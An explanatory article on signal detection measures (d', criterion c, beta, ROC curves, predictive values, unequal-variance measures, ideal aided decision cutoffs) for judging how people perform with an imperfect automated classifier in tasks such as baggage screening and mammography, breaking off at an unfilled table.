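# Signal detection measures for a person working with an imperfect automated classifier

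## The four outcomes, and why hits and false alarms are counted separately

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, and it provides the standard measures for scoring them. Researchers use it when a person searches for something, such as a bomb in a bag or a tumour on a mammogram, with an automated classifier that gives its own verdict on each case and is sometimes wrong. The classifier is the *aid*. The person and the aid together are the *team*, and the person's final answers count as the team's answers. Much of the research asks whether people depend on the aid as much as they should, where depending on it means letting its verdict influence one's own. To answer that, researchers need to measure how well the aid, the person alone, and the team perform on the same scale.

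Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and sonar after the Second World War. Operators then had to pick weak signals out of noisy clutter, and a group at the University of Michigan studied how people do it (Acoustics Today, 2015). The mathematics first described electronic receivers. Tanner and Swets extended it in 1954 to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations, and a 1966 book by Green and Swets spread it through psychology. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) gives this history and lists among the theory's advantages that the same measures apply to a human, a machine or the two working jointly.

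### Truth against answer

Each image either contains a target or does not, and the answer is either "target" or "no target". That makes four outcomes.

| | Answer: "target" | Answer: "no target" |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | hit | miss |
| **No target present** | false alarm | correct rejection |

At an airport checkpoint, the columns are the officer's two possible actions, clearing a bag as harmless or sending it for a second search. The officer has seconds to choose, and a second search typically involves a test for traces of explosive and a hand search of the bag (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). A false alarm therefore takes some minutes of work and tries a passenger's patience, while a miss lets a prohibited item through.

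The *hit rate* is the share of target images that get the answer "target", and the *false alarm rate* is the share of target-free images that get the same answer. These two rates fully describe performance because each row of the table sums to 100%, so the miss and correct rejection rates follow from them. For example, a hit rate of 0.80 means a miss rate of 0.20.

The table can be filled in for anyone or anything that gives yes-or-no answers. Here there are three tables, one for the aid's raw verdicts, one for the person working unaided, and one for the team. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one, and modelled the pair as a single detection system with two noisy and partly correlated channels. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal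 Detection Task*, likewise treat the aided decision as a collaboration in which two parties reach separate judgements that somebody has to combine. The aid is meant to make the team's results better than the person's alone, but Bartlett and McCarley point to cases where people did worse with an aid than without one.

### A thousand images

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a target. The share of cases with a target is the *prevalence*, here 10%. The aid has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. The unaided person has a hit rate of 0.70 and the same false alarm rate. For comparison, the last row of the table below shows someone who clears every image without looking.

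| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 89% |
| Unaided person | 70 | 30 | 90 | 810 | 88% |
| "No target" every time | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% |

Clearing every image has the highest percent correct of the three, even though it finds no targets. This is because percent correct gives every image the same weight, and 900 of the 1,000 images have no target. The person finds 70 targets that clearing every image would miss, but also raises 90 false alarms and so scores two points lower. Percent correct is even more misleading when targets are rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, clearing every image scores 99%.

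Using a balanced set of images doesn't fully solve this problem. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines a memory test with 25 familiar and 25 new faces. One participant correctly identifies 84% of the familiar faces and 84% of the new ones. Another says "familiar" much more readily, and correctly identifies 98% of the familiar faces but only 50% of the new ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74% correct, which suggests a difference in memory. In the analysis that follows, their memories are equally good, and they differ only in how much familiarity they require before saying "familiar".

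The hit rate has a worse defect when used alone, since anyone can raise it to 1 by saying "target" every time. A less extreme shift matters for judging aids. Suppose that the person in the example starts to report more of the doubtful images, so that hits rise from 70 to 80 and false alarms from 90 to 150. The hit rate is now 0.80, equal to the aid's, but the false alarm rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.17 (150 out of 900) and percent correct has fallen from 88% to 83%. If these figures came from a trial of a new aid, it would be correct to report either that detection had risen by ten percentage points or that the answers had become less accurate. Neither figure shows whether the person has got any better at telling targets from non-targets.

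### Evidence and the cutoff

Signal detection theory models how answers are produced. In the model, each image gives some amount of evidence for a target, which can be pictured as a position on a line. For an automated classifier, the evidence is a score that anybody can read. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives another example with a visible score, in which a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a checklist. When a person looks at an X-ray, the evidence is hidden, and is something like how suspicious a shape looks to them.

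Evidence is noisy, so some harmless bags look alarming and some bombs look like hairdryers. Target images produce higher evidence values on average than target-free images, but the two spreads overlap. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both spreads are normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. Evidence above a *cutoff*, also called the criterion, leads to the answer "target", and evidence below it leads to "no target". The hit rate is the share of the target curve above the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the share of the target-free curve above it.

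Lowering the cutoff makes the observer more *liberal*, with more hits and more false alarms. Raising it makes the observer more *conservative*, with fewer of both. As long as the curves overlap, no cutoff eliminates both misses and false alarms. Increasing hits while reducing false alarms requires moving the curves further apart, which takes better evidence, such as a sharper image, a better-trained eye, or an informative second opinion.

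The *sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to calculate this distance. The calculation uses the function z, where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Proportions under one half give negative values. Spreadsheets have the function built in (NORM.S.INV in Excel).

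Now put the peak of the target-free curve at 0, the peak of the target curve at d', and the cutoff at some point k. The share of the target-free curve above k is the false alarm rate (FAR), which makes z(FAR) equal to −k. The share of the target curve above k is the hit rate (HR), which makes z(HR) equal to d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k altogether:

d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

The cutoff has dropped out, and that is the whole attraction of the measure. Adding the two instead of subtracting them isolates the cutoff:

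c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

This works out as k − d'/2, the distance from the cutoff to the point midway between the peaks. A c of zero means no leaning either way, a negative c is liberal and a positive c is conservative. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, as Stanislaw and Todorov warn, and then the meanings swap.)

For the example, the relevant values are z(0.80) = 0.84, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.10) = −1.28.

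| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Unaided person | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Same person, reporting more freely | 0.80 | 0.167 | 1.81 | 0.06 |

The person who went from 70 hits to 80 still has a d' of 1.81, but c fell from 0.38 to 0.06. The person has become readier to say "target" and is no better at telling targets from non-targets. The aid reaches the same 80 hits with 60 fewer false alarms, so its d' is higher. A clinic may still gladly accept sixty more follow-up examinations to find ten more tumours, and the best cutoff depends on prevalence and the consequences of each kind of error. However, the person could have made the same shift without the software.

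Many papers still report an older measure of the cutoff, β. It is the height of the target curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the target-free curve there, which gives how many times as likely that amount of evidence is with a target as without one. It can be calculated from the other two measures as β = exp(c × d'). β is 1 when the cutoff is where the curves cross, above 1 for a conservative observer and below 1 for a liberal one. The aid's β is 1.60 and the unaided person's is 1.98. Because β depends on d', it can change when only sensitivity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov give this as one reason why c is now commonly preferred.

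The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the cutoff moves from very strict to very lax. It arcs from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for the person with a d' of 1.81 includes hit and false alarm rates of 0.40 and 0.02; 0.70 and 0.10; 0.80 and 0.167; and 0.90 and 0.30. The aid's curve lies above the person's everywhere between the corners. An observer with no sensitivity has equal hit and false alarm rates at every cutoff, so their curve is the diagonal. The area under the curve is the proportion of correct choices an observer would make if shown two images side by side, one with a target and one without, and asked which has the target. With these values of d', the person would choose correctly about 90% of the time and the aid about 93%.

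If the two curves are not normal or not equally wide, d' changes as the cutoff moves, which is a real concern in search tasks. d' also can't be calculated directly when either rate is 0 or 1, because z has no finite value there. Someone who finds all 25 targets gets no usable score until the analyst lowers the hit rate, commonly to 24.5 out of 25. When a person clears every image, both rates are 0, and most researchers set d' to 0, which seems fair.

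A moved cutoff can be mistaken for a change in ability, as happened in radiology. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this remained a disturbing puzzle until different cutoffs were found to be partly responsible. Radiologists were then told to go through all images with a liberal cutoff first, then re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one.

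A similar problem arises in long watches for rare targets, where people detect fewer targets as time passes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) complain in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers have persistently interpreted this decline as a loss of sensitivity, though many of the experiments recorded little besides the hit rate. A loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a more conservative cutoff lowers both. If false alarms were close to zero at the start, they have almost no room to fall, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Stanislaw and Todorov think the cutoff is the usual cause among factory inspectors. The two causes need different remedies, since a rest break will not do much for someone who has only become more cautious.

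### What an alarm is worth

The hit rate is how often the aid alarms when a target is present, and the false alarm rate is how often it alarms when there is no target. But the person at the screen needs to know how likely a target is once the aid has alarmed. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of the aid's alarms that are right. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cases without an alarm that have no target. Both predictive values are calculated down the columns of the outcome table, while the hit and false alarm rates are calculated along its rows.

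In the example, the aid raises 170 alarms, of which 80 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 0.47. It raises no alarm on the other 830 images, and 810 of those have no target, so its negative predictive value is 0.976. More than half of the alarms are false even though the false alarm rate is only 10%, because the 90 false alarms are 10% of the 900 target-free images but 53% of the 170 alarms.

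Columns mix images with and without targets, and that is how prevalence gets in. Writing p for prevalence, Bayes' rule gives

positive predictive value = p × HR / [p × HR + (1 − p) × FAR]

and the same aid, with its hit rate and false alarm rate untouched, looks very different from one setting to another:

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
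| 10% | 0.47 | 0.976 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.998 |

A laboratory test in which half the images contain targets might correspond to the top row, and a real checkpoint to something below the bottom one. A predictive value therefore belongs to a place as much as to an aid, and somebody who moves the aid has to work it out afresh. The hit rate and the false alarm rate each stay inside one row of the outcome table, so prevalence does not enter their definitions. (It can still enter people's behaviour. Sterchi and colleagues note that when most images contain a target, observers shift towards saying "target", and both rates go up. A classifier with a fixed threshold has no such habit.)

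People find it hard to work out from an aid's hit and false alarm rates how likely a threat is when the aid alarms. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport aid that catches 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags, where one bag in a hundred holds a threat. When this aid alarms, the probability of a threat is 16%. They suggest that the officer could then attend to other work for 84 alarms in every 100. That seems hasty, because the officer doesn't know which 84 alarms are false.

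Their experiment is more persuasive than that inference. Sixty participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for a person in photographs from simulated drones, with help from an imperfect detector. Each was told either the detector's overall success rate, its predictive values, or its hit and correct rejection rates. Those given the hit and correct rejection rates relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the others. Du and colleagues conclude that designers should not give users those rates directly. The user therefore needs the column figures to act on the aid's output, even though the evaluator needs the row figures to judge the aid.

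### Misuse and disuse

Relying on an aid more than its quality warrants is *misuse*, and relying on it less is *disuse*. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described misuse as overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

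Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, often in systems whose designers set the threshold without considering how rare the condition was. In the example of the thousand images, a person who checks the aid's alarms will find that most are false and may well stop checking. That reaction is natural, but it can be wrong, because the aid still sorts the images very usefully. The chance of a target is one in ten before the aid classifies an image, nearly one in two after an alarm, and about one in forty when there is no alarm. The aid also has a higher d' than the person who is losing patience with it. Someone who skips every image without an alarm makes the opposite mistake, because those images include 20 of the 100 targets, and an attentive person would probably have caught a few of them.

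These definitions depend mostly on the word "warrants". A person who follows a good aid will sometimes make an error as a result, and a person who overrules it will sometimes be right, so a single accident or rescue is weak evidence for or against misuse. Showing misuse requires many cases and a standard for how much weight a verdict from an aid of a given quality deserves.

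## Which sensitivity measure to trust in a search task

A measure of sensitivity should stay the same when only the cutoff moves. d' does this if the evidence varies as much across target images as it does across target-free images. In a search task, it usually varies more across target images because targets differ so much from one another. For example, a gun lying flat in a half-empty bag is much easier to spot than a knife seen end-on among cables.

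Suppose that half the targets raise the evidence by 1 unit and the other half by 3, on top of noise with a standard deviation of 1. Target images then average 2, but their standard deviation is about 1.4, while that of the target-free images is still 1. (The mixture is not exactly a bell curve, though a wide bell curve describes it better than a narrow one.)

### Measures that allow for unequal spread

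Let s be the spread of the target-free evidence divided by the spread of the target evidence, so that s is below 1 when targets vary in difficulty. Put the target-free peak at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the target peak at μ with a standard deviation of 1/s, and the cutoff at k. As before, z(FAR) is −k. But z(HR) is now s(μ − k), because the distance from cutoff to peak counts in wider units. Subtracting s times the first from the second removes k and leaves sμ. Dividing μ by the root-mean-square of the two spreads then gives

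d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(HR) − s·z(FAR)]

When s is 1, this is d' again.

Choosing a sensitivity measure means assuming a shape for the ROC curve. When z(HR) is plotted against z(FAR), a constant d' gives a straight line with a slope of 1, and a constant d_a gives a straight line with a slope of s. When the untransformed rates are plotted, the curve for d' is symmetrical, while the curve for d_a with s below 1 rises steeply on the left and flattens early. On that second curve, a strict observer finds the easy targets with almost no false alarms, but an observer who keeps lowering the cutoff makes more and more false alarms for each additional hard target.

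A' ("A-prime") estimates the area under the ROC curve from one pair of rates:

A' = 0.5 + (HR − FAR)(1 + HR − FAR) / [4 × HR × (1 − FAR)]

The formula for A' holds when the hit rate is at least as high as the false alarm rate. It contains no bell curves, but it still assumes a shape for the curve relating hits to false alarms, because one point cannot determine that curve. The unaided person in the thousand-image example, with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, has an A' of 0.88. Someone who finds 52% of the targets with no false alarms has the same A'. A' therefore implies that the unaided person could match that result with a stricter cutoff, which is a strong assumption when nobody has observed them at that cutoff. The A' curve is also symmetrical, so it fits variable targets no better than d' does.

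Researchers can avoid assuming a shape for the ROC curve by measuring several points on it and joining them with straight lines. The area under those lines, A_g, needs more data than a measure based on one point, and with few points it is too small because the lines run below the curve. Changing the instructions, the payoffs or the prevalence yields one point per condition, whereas confidence ratings yield several points from a single condition. Counting only the most confident "target" answers gives the strictest point, adding the next most confident gives the second, and so on up to the most lenient.

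### The test with airport screeners

Sterchi and colleagues tested these measures by deliberately moving the cutoff. In their first experiment, 31 certified screeners judged 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, an explosive device or another prohibited item. Half of these items came from the airport's own training system and half were new to the screeners. The screeners decided as they would at work for two blocks of images, and for the other two they were told to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless.

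The researchers excluded ten of the 31 participants, whose answers hardly changed under the second instruction, because they wanted to see how the measures behave when a cutoff moves. The means for the other 21 were as follows, with d_a calculated at s = 0.6, a value from earlier studies.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | A' | d_a | A_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known items, normal | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.916 | 2.03 | 0.894 |
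| Known items, liberal | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.899 | 2.08 | 0.906 |
| New items, normal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 0.851 | 1.28 | 0.799 |
| New items, liberal | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.817 | 1.19 | 0.793 |

d' and A' fell significantly for both kinds of item. The changes in d_a and A_g were small and not significant. With 21 people, that does not prove they were zero, but it counts in favour of d_a that nobody fitted its slope to these data.

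The liberal instruction seems to have changed what the screeners decided rather than what they saw, so the lower d' probably doesn't mean they got worse at the task. They took longer under this instruction, 11.2 seconds instead of 6.8 for a correctly cleared bag, and extra time should help if it has any effect. Eye tracking of 18 of them also showed no reliable change in how often they looked at the item (71% and 74% of images for known items, 74% and 73% for new ones).

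Individual slopes from this experiment had medians of 0.53 and 0.56, with very wide margins of error. To narrow these margins, the researchers collected confidence ratings on a five-point scale from 124 screeners in the second experiment, again on 128 images, which gave nine ROC points for each person. Among the 122 screeners with usable answers, the average hit rate was 0.70 and the average false alarm rate was 0.07. The points fell roughly on straight lines in z units, as d_a requires, with a mean slope of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60) and a median of 0.50.

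Sterchi and colleagues recommend looking at the raw rates first. If hits go up and false alarms go down, performance has improved on any of these measures. The choice of measure matters when both rates move in the same direction. In that case, they advise calculating both d' and d_a with s = 0.5, and treating the two results as limits. They caution against using 0.5 for every task. One study of newly trained airport screeners implies a slope above 1, and nobody has shown that the value from baggage screening applies to medical images. A low slope also gives implausible results for weak observers. With s = 0.5, a person with a hit rate of 0.40 and a false alarm rate of 0.20 would do worse than chance if a more lenient criterion raised their false alarm rate above about 0.63.

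### What a moved cutoff does to a trial of an aid

Suppose s is 0.5 for the unaided person at 0.70 and 0.10. If only the cutoff moves, the person's results change like this:

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | d' | A' | d_a (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.81 | 0.88 | 1.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 1.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 0.84 | 1.47 |

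An aid that only makes this person readier to say "target" could move them from the second row to the third without changing their judgement. Their d' would fall from 1.81 to 1.59, and an evaluator who calculated it might wrongly conclude that the aid had damaged their judgement. Similarly, an aid that only made the same person more cautious would raise d' without improving their judgement.

Calculating sensitivity at both limits of the slope s shows which conclusions depend on it. If the team has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, d' rises to 1.88 and d_a to 1.84, so the team is more sensitive than the unaided person at either limit. If the hit rate is 0.80 instead, d' falls to 1.68 while d_a rises to 1.60. Whether the aid helped then depends on the slope, and the evaluator needs confidence ratings to estimate it because one pair of rates is not enough. Comparisons at equal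 false alarm rates avoid this problem, because the higher hit rate means higher sensitivity for any s. The earlier comparison of the aid with the unaided person avoids it, since both had a false alarm rate of 0.10.

Older trials often recorded response times but not confidence ratings. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, treat faster answers as more confident and use them to build the ROC curve. In 11 datasets from 1,152 people detecting faint gratings or letters, d_a averaged 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from confidence ratings, and the two agreed closely from person to person (average correlation 0.88). d' averaged 1.85, about a third higher than d_a, and the excess was larger for people with stricter cutoffs. Speed and confidence also carried less information about accuracy than the standard theory predicts,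 which lowers d_a and explains part of the gap. The spread of the target evidence was especially large in two of the datasets in which difficulty varied from trial to trial, as expected if variable targets contribute to the problem.

The method may not transfer easily to aided search. A person searching a bag or a mammogram can answer "no target" quickly because they gave up early, and time spent reading the aid's verdict would make the measurement even less reliable. Miyoshi and colleagues advise against using the method for memory tests, where response times were much less informative about accuracy.

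### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when they cut prevalence from 50% to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Training does not seem to abolish the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and US airport screeners among those affected. Both groups look for rare targets; breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

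False alarms usually fall too, which suggests a stricter cutoff. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. The cutoff was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while d' did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in the cutoff, so the true figure may be lower.

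People may have lost some ability despite that last result. If the slope in these tasks is near 0.5, a stricter cutoff alone should raise d', as from 1.59 to 1.99 in the table above, so a flat d' would mean that people had lost some ability. In Wolfe's baggage experiments, as Sterchi and colleagues summarise them, hits and false alarms fell together along a line with a slope of about 0.6, as they would if only the cutoff had changed. The 62 comparisons range from letters to medical images and probably have various slopes, so an average d' cannot show whether people lost ability.

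A searcher decides both how suspicious an object must look to count as a target and when to stop looking. A person who stops sooner misses targets they never examined, but also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless object for a target. The hit and false-alarm rates both fall and c rises, even if the person judges each object exactly as before. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a T among 24 letter-like shapes at 10% prevalence. Those who searched longer before answering "no target" did much better, with a correlation of 0.79 between search time and accuracy (hits minus false alarms). If people stop looking early when an aid flags nothing, both rates would therefore change in much the same way as if the aid had made them more sceptical, and only search times or eye movements could distinguish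 the two effects.

Most attempts to help people detect rare targets have had little success. Peltier and Becker report that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried raised detection. It added short periods in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. It also raised false alarms, which suggests another shift in the cutoff rather than better sensitivity.

In a trial of an aid at 50% prevalence, participants probably use a more liberal cutoff than they would at work. Caruso and colleagues also found that the cutoff shifted more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Few screeners get this feedback, although airports insert fictional threats among real bags partly to provide it.

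### Long watches

Tiredness raises the same question as rarity, since people also detect fewer targets as a long watch goes on. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed this *vigilance decrement* to a stricter cutoff, while Mackworth and Taylor found a falling d'. The dispute continues, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) covers 75 years of experiments on it. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of the apparent loss in modern tasks comes from false alarm rates too low to fall any further.

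This artefact can be large even with equal spreads. Suppose an inspector begins with a hit rate of 0.80 and one false alarm in 100 target-free images, which gives a d' of 3.17. An hour later the inspector's cutoff is one standard deviation stricter, but ability has not changed. The hit rate is now 0.44, and the expected number of false alarms in 100 target-free images is 0.04, so the inspector almost certainly makes none. The analyst enters half a false alarm, as is customary, and gets a d' of 2.42, which is 0.75 lower than before.

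Thomson and colleagues tested the point by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the non-targets included animals without four legs as well as household objects, and these animals drew more false alarms than the objects did. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they scored all the words together, but when they scored only the animal names, the decline disappeared and the shift in cutoff remained.

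Lapses can also look like a loss of sensitivity. If the person with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 looks away for a fifth of the images and says nothing, the rates drop to 0.56 and 0.08. d' falls from 1.81 to 1.56 and c rises from 0.38 to 0.63, although the person's eyesight and standards haven't changed. Klein and Feltmate mention a large set of data that showed signs of lost sensitivity until researchers used a model that included lapses, and then showed signs of lapses instead. A' has a separate artefact. In simulations, it fell whenever the cutoff moved away from neutral in either direction. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity, and that seems right given how many kinds of task showed one.

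Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a task that might provide better data. People watch a stream of images and respond to the one in ten that lasts 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection drops within about three minutes, so a single session can produce the decline several times, and changes to the rewards or instructions could raise the false alarms to a usable level. They have not yet reported results from this version, and their analysis assumes the two spreads are constant.

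*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined over 170,000 cases from real screening, read by seven people in England. Readers recalled 2.3% more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Because cancer is so rare, nearly all recalls are false alarms, so false alarms in effect fell as reading went on. A loss of sensitivity alone would have raised them. A stricter cutoff or a quicker search could explain the fall, but recall rates cannot show which it was without the number of missed cancers.

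### Scoring rules that change the result

Corrections for rates of 0 and 1 matter in other tasks besides long watches. Caruso and colleagues used the common 1/(2N) rule, which moves a rate of 0 or 1 inward by half an answer out of N images. Sterchi and colleagues used the log-linear rule, which adds 0.5 to each person's counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of target and non-target images, even when the rates aren't extreme. Under either rule, the number of images affects the score. The 1/(2N) rule turns a perfect 10 out of 10 into 0.95 and a perfect 100 out of 100 into 0.995, and this difference in hit rate alone changes d' by 0.93. An evaluator should therefore give people the same number of images with and without the aid.

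Pooling several people's answers before calculating d' causes a different error. Suppose two people both have a d' of 1.81 under the equal-spread model, but one is strict, with hit and false-alarm rates of 0.40 and 0.02, and the other is lax, with rates of 0.90 and 0.30. Their average rates are 0.65 and 0.16, which give a d' of only 1.38. If an aid brought their cutoffs closer together, the pooled d' would rise even though neither person's sensitivity had improved. Pooling can also distort the shape of an ROC curve and therefore the estimate of s.

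Calculating d' for each person and then averaging is better than pooling everyone's answers, provided each person gave enough answers. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, asked 786 people which of their online teammates were AI systems. The pooled answers gave a d' of 0.12 and the individual values averaged −0.01, but each person made only two judgements, far too few for an individual d' to mean much.

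Finally, a yes-or-no score does not record where the person thought the target was. An officer who says "target" because of a hairdryer scores a lucky hit if the bag also holds a bomb. Sterchi and colleagues had screeners mark the item's location in their second experiment, but they collected the marks for another study and did not use them in the scoring. Lucky hits are easy to estimate if harmless objects cause false alarms equally often in bags with and without a target. On that assumption, the person with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 finds about 67 targets in 100 and gets 3 more by luck. After the liberal shift to 0.77 and 0.20, the person finds about 71 and gets 6 more by luck.

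A person can correctly report that a target is present while pointing to the wrong place. At a checkpoint this may do no harm, since a second search might still find the bomb, but in a clinic it can lead to a biopsy that misses the tumour. Whether a measure takes location into account matters most when the aid marks the wrong place. If the measure ignores location, following the aid counts as a hit even though neither the person nor the aid has found the target.

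If a hit counts only when the person's mark falls on the target, the hit rate should not be used to calculate d'. Someone who says "target" at random on a fifth of all images and marks random spots would have a false alarm rate of 0.20 but hardly any located hits, so their d' would be strongly negative when it should be zero. Radiology researchers instead use a *localisation ROC curve*, which plots the share of targets that people both report and locate against the false alarm rate. Unlike an ordinary ROC curve, it need not reach the top right corner, because a person can say "target" on every image and still mark the wrong places.

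## How well an ideal user of the aid would score in theory

To judge misuse and disuse, we need to know the score a person would get by making the best possible use of the aid. Sorkin and Woods modeled the person and the aid as two detectors in series, where the aid gives a verdict and then the person examines the evidence and decides. They found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the aid's cutoff. Designers usually choose the cutoff that gives the aid alone the best detection and false alarm rates. In Sorkin and Woods's analysis, that cutoff is wrong for the pair, because the best one depends on the person using the aid.

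In the *contingent criterion model*, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985, the person should use one cutoff after an alarm and another after silence. According to Bartlett and McCarley, this model has become the most common account of how people work with yes-or-no aids.

### From the aid's verdict to the person's cutoff

Let q be the probability of a target just before the person looks at an image. The odds of a target are then q/(1 − q). Looking at the image supplies evidence, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely that evidence is with a target as without one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the person should say "target" whenever the resulting odds are above 1. That happens when the likelihood ratio is above

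β = (1 − q)/q

This is the same β as before, but now it is the value the person ought to use. The aid affects β only through q. With no aid, q is the prevalence. After an alarm, q is the aid's positive predictive value, and after silence it is 1 minus the negative predictive value.

β then has to become a position on the evidence line. Put the peaks of the person's two curves at −d'/2 and d'/2, so that zero is the midpoint. For bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at point x is simply d' times x. The ideal cutoff is therefore

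c = ln(β)/d'

where d' is the person's own unaided sensitivity. (If targets vary in difficulty and the curves have unequal widths, the rule for β still holds but this conversion does not.)

The person's hit rate at any cutoff is Φ(d'/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−d'/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x, the reverse of z. The team's rates are averages of the person's rates after an alarm and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs:

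team HR = HR of aid × HR of person after alarm + (1 − HR of aid) × HR of person after silence

team FAR = FAR of aid × FAR of person after alarm + (1 − FAR of aid) × FAR of person after silence

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out the whole calculation in this form. Subtracting z(team FAR) from z(team HR) gives the team's d'.

### The thousand images with an ideal user

In the thousand-image example, the aid alarms on 80 of the 100 target images and 90 of the 900 target-free ones. After an alarm, β is 90/80, or 1.125. After silence, it is 810/20, or 40.5. The person's d' is 1.806, which puts the cutoffs at 0.07 after an alarm and 2.05 after silence.

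After an alarm, the ideal user judges the image nearly as if targets and non-targets were equally common. When the aid gives no alarm, the user's cutoff is more than one standard deviation above the peak of the target curve, so the user answers "target" only when the target is obvious.

| | Target images | Called "target" | Target-free images | Called "target" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alarms | 80 | 63.9 | 90 | 15.0 |
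| Aid is silent | 20 | 2.5 | 810 | 1.3 |
| Total | 100 | 66.4 | 900 | 16.3 |

The team has a hit rate of 0.66, a false alarm rate of 0.018 and a d' of 2.52, and it classifies 95.0% of images correctly. The ideal user overrules 91 of the 170 alarms, 16 of which were correct. Frequent disagreement with an aid is therefore poor evidence of disuse. A low rate of compliance may be appropriate when the aid's positive predictive value is 0.47.

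Without help, the same person found 70 targets but raised 90 false alarms, which is far too many if a false alarm is as bad as a miss and only one image in ten has a target. Under those conditions, the best unaided β is 9 and the best unaided cutoff is 1.22. At that cutoff the person finds 38 targets, raises 15 false alarms and gets 92.2% right. The ideal user's 66 hits should be compared with these 38, because the false alarm rates are nearly the same.

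### What a miss costs

Few people would count a missed bomb and a needless bag search as equally bad. The costs enter β as a multiplier:

β = (1 − q)/q × U

U = (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

The numerator is the loss from a false alarm compared with the right answer, and the denominator is the same loss for a miss. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) call U the payoff ratio in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. If the loss from a miss is ten times the loss from a false alarm, U is 0.1 and both cutoffs move down by the same distance. The results for the ideal user, with and without the aid, are as follows.

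| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cutoff after alarm | Cutoff after silence | Team HR | Team FAR | Unaided HR | Unaided FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
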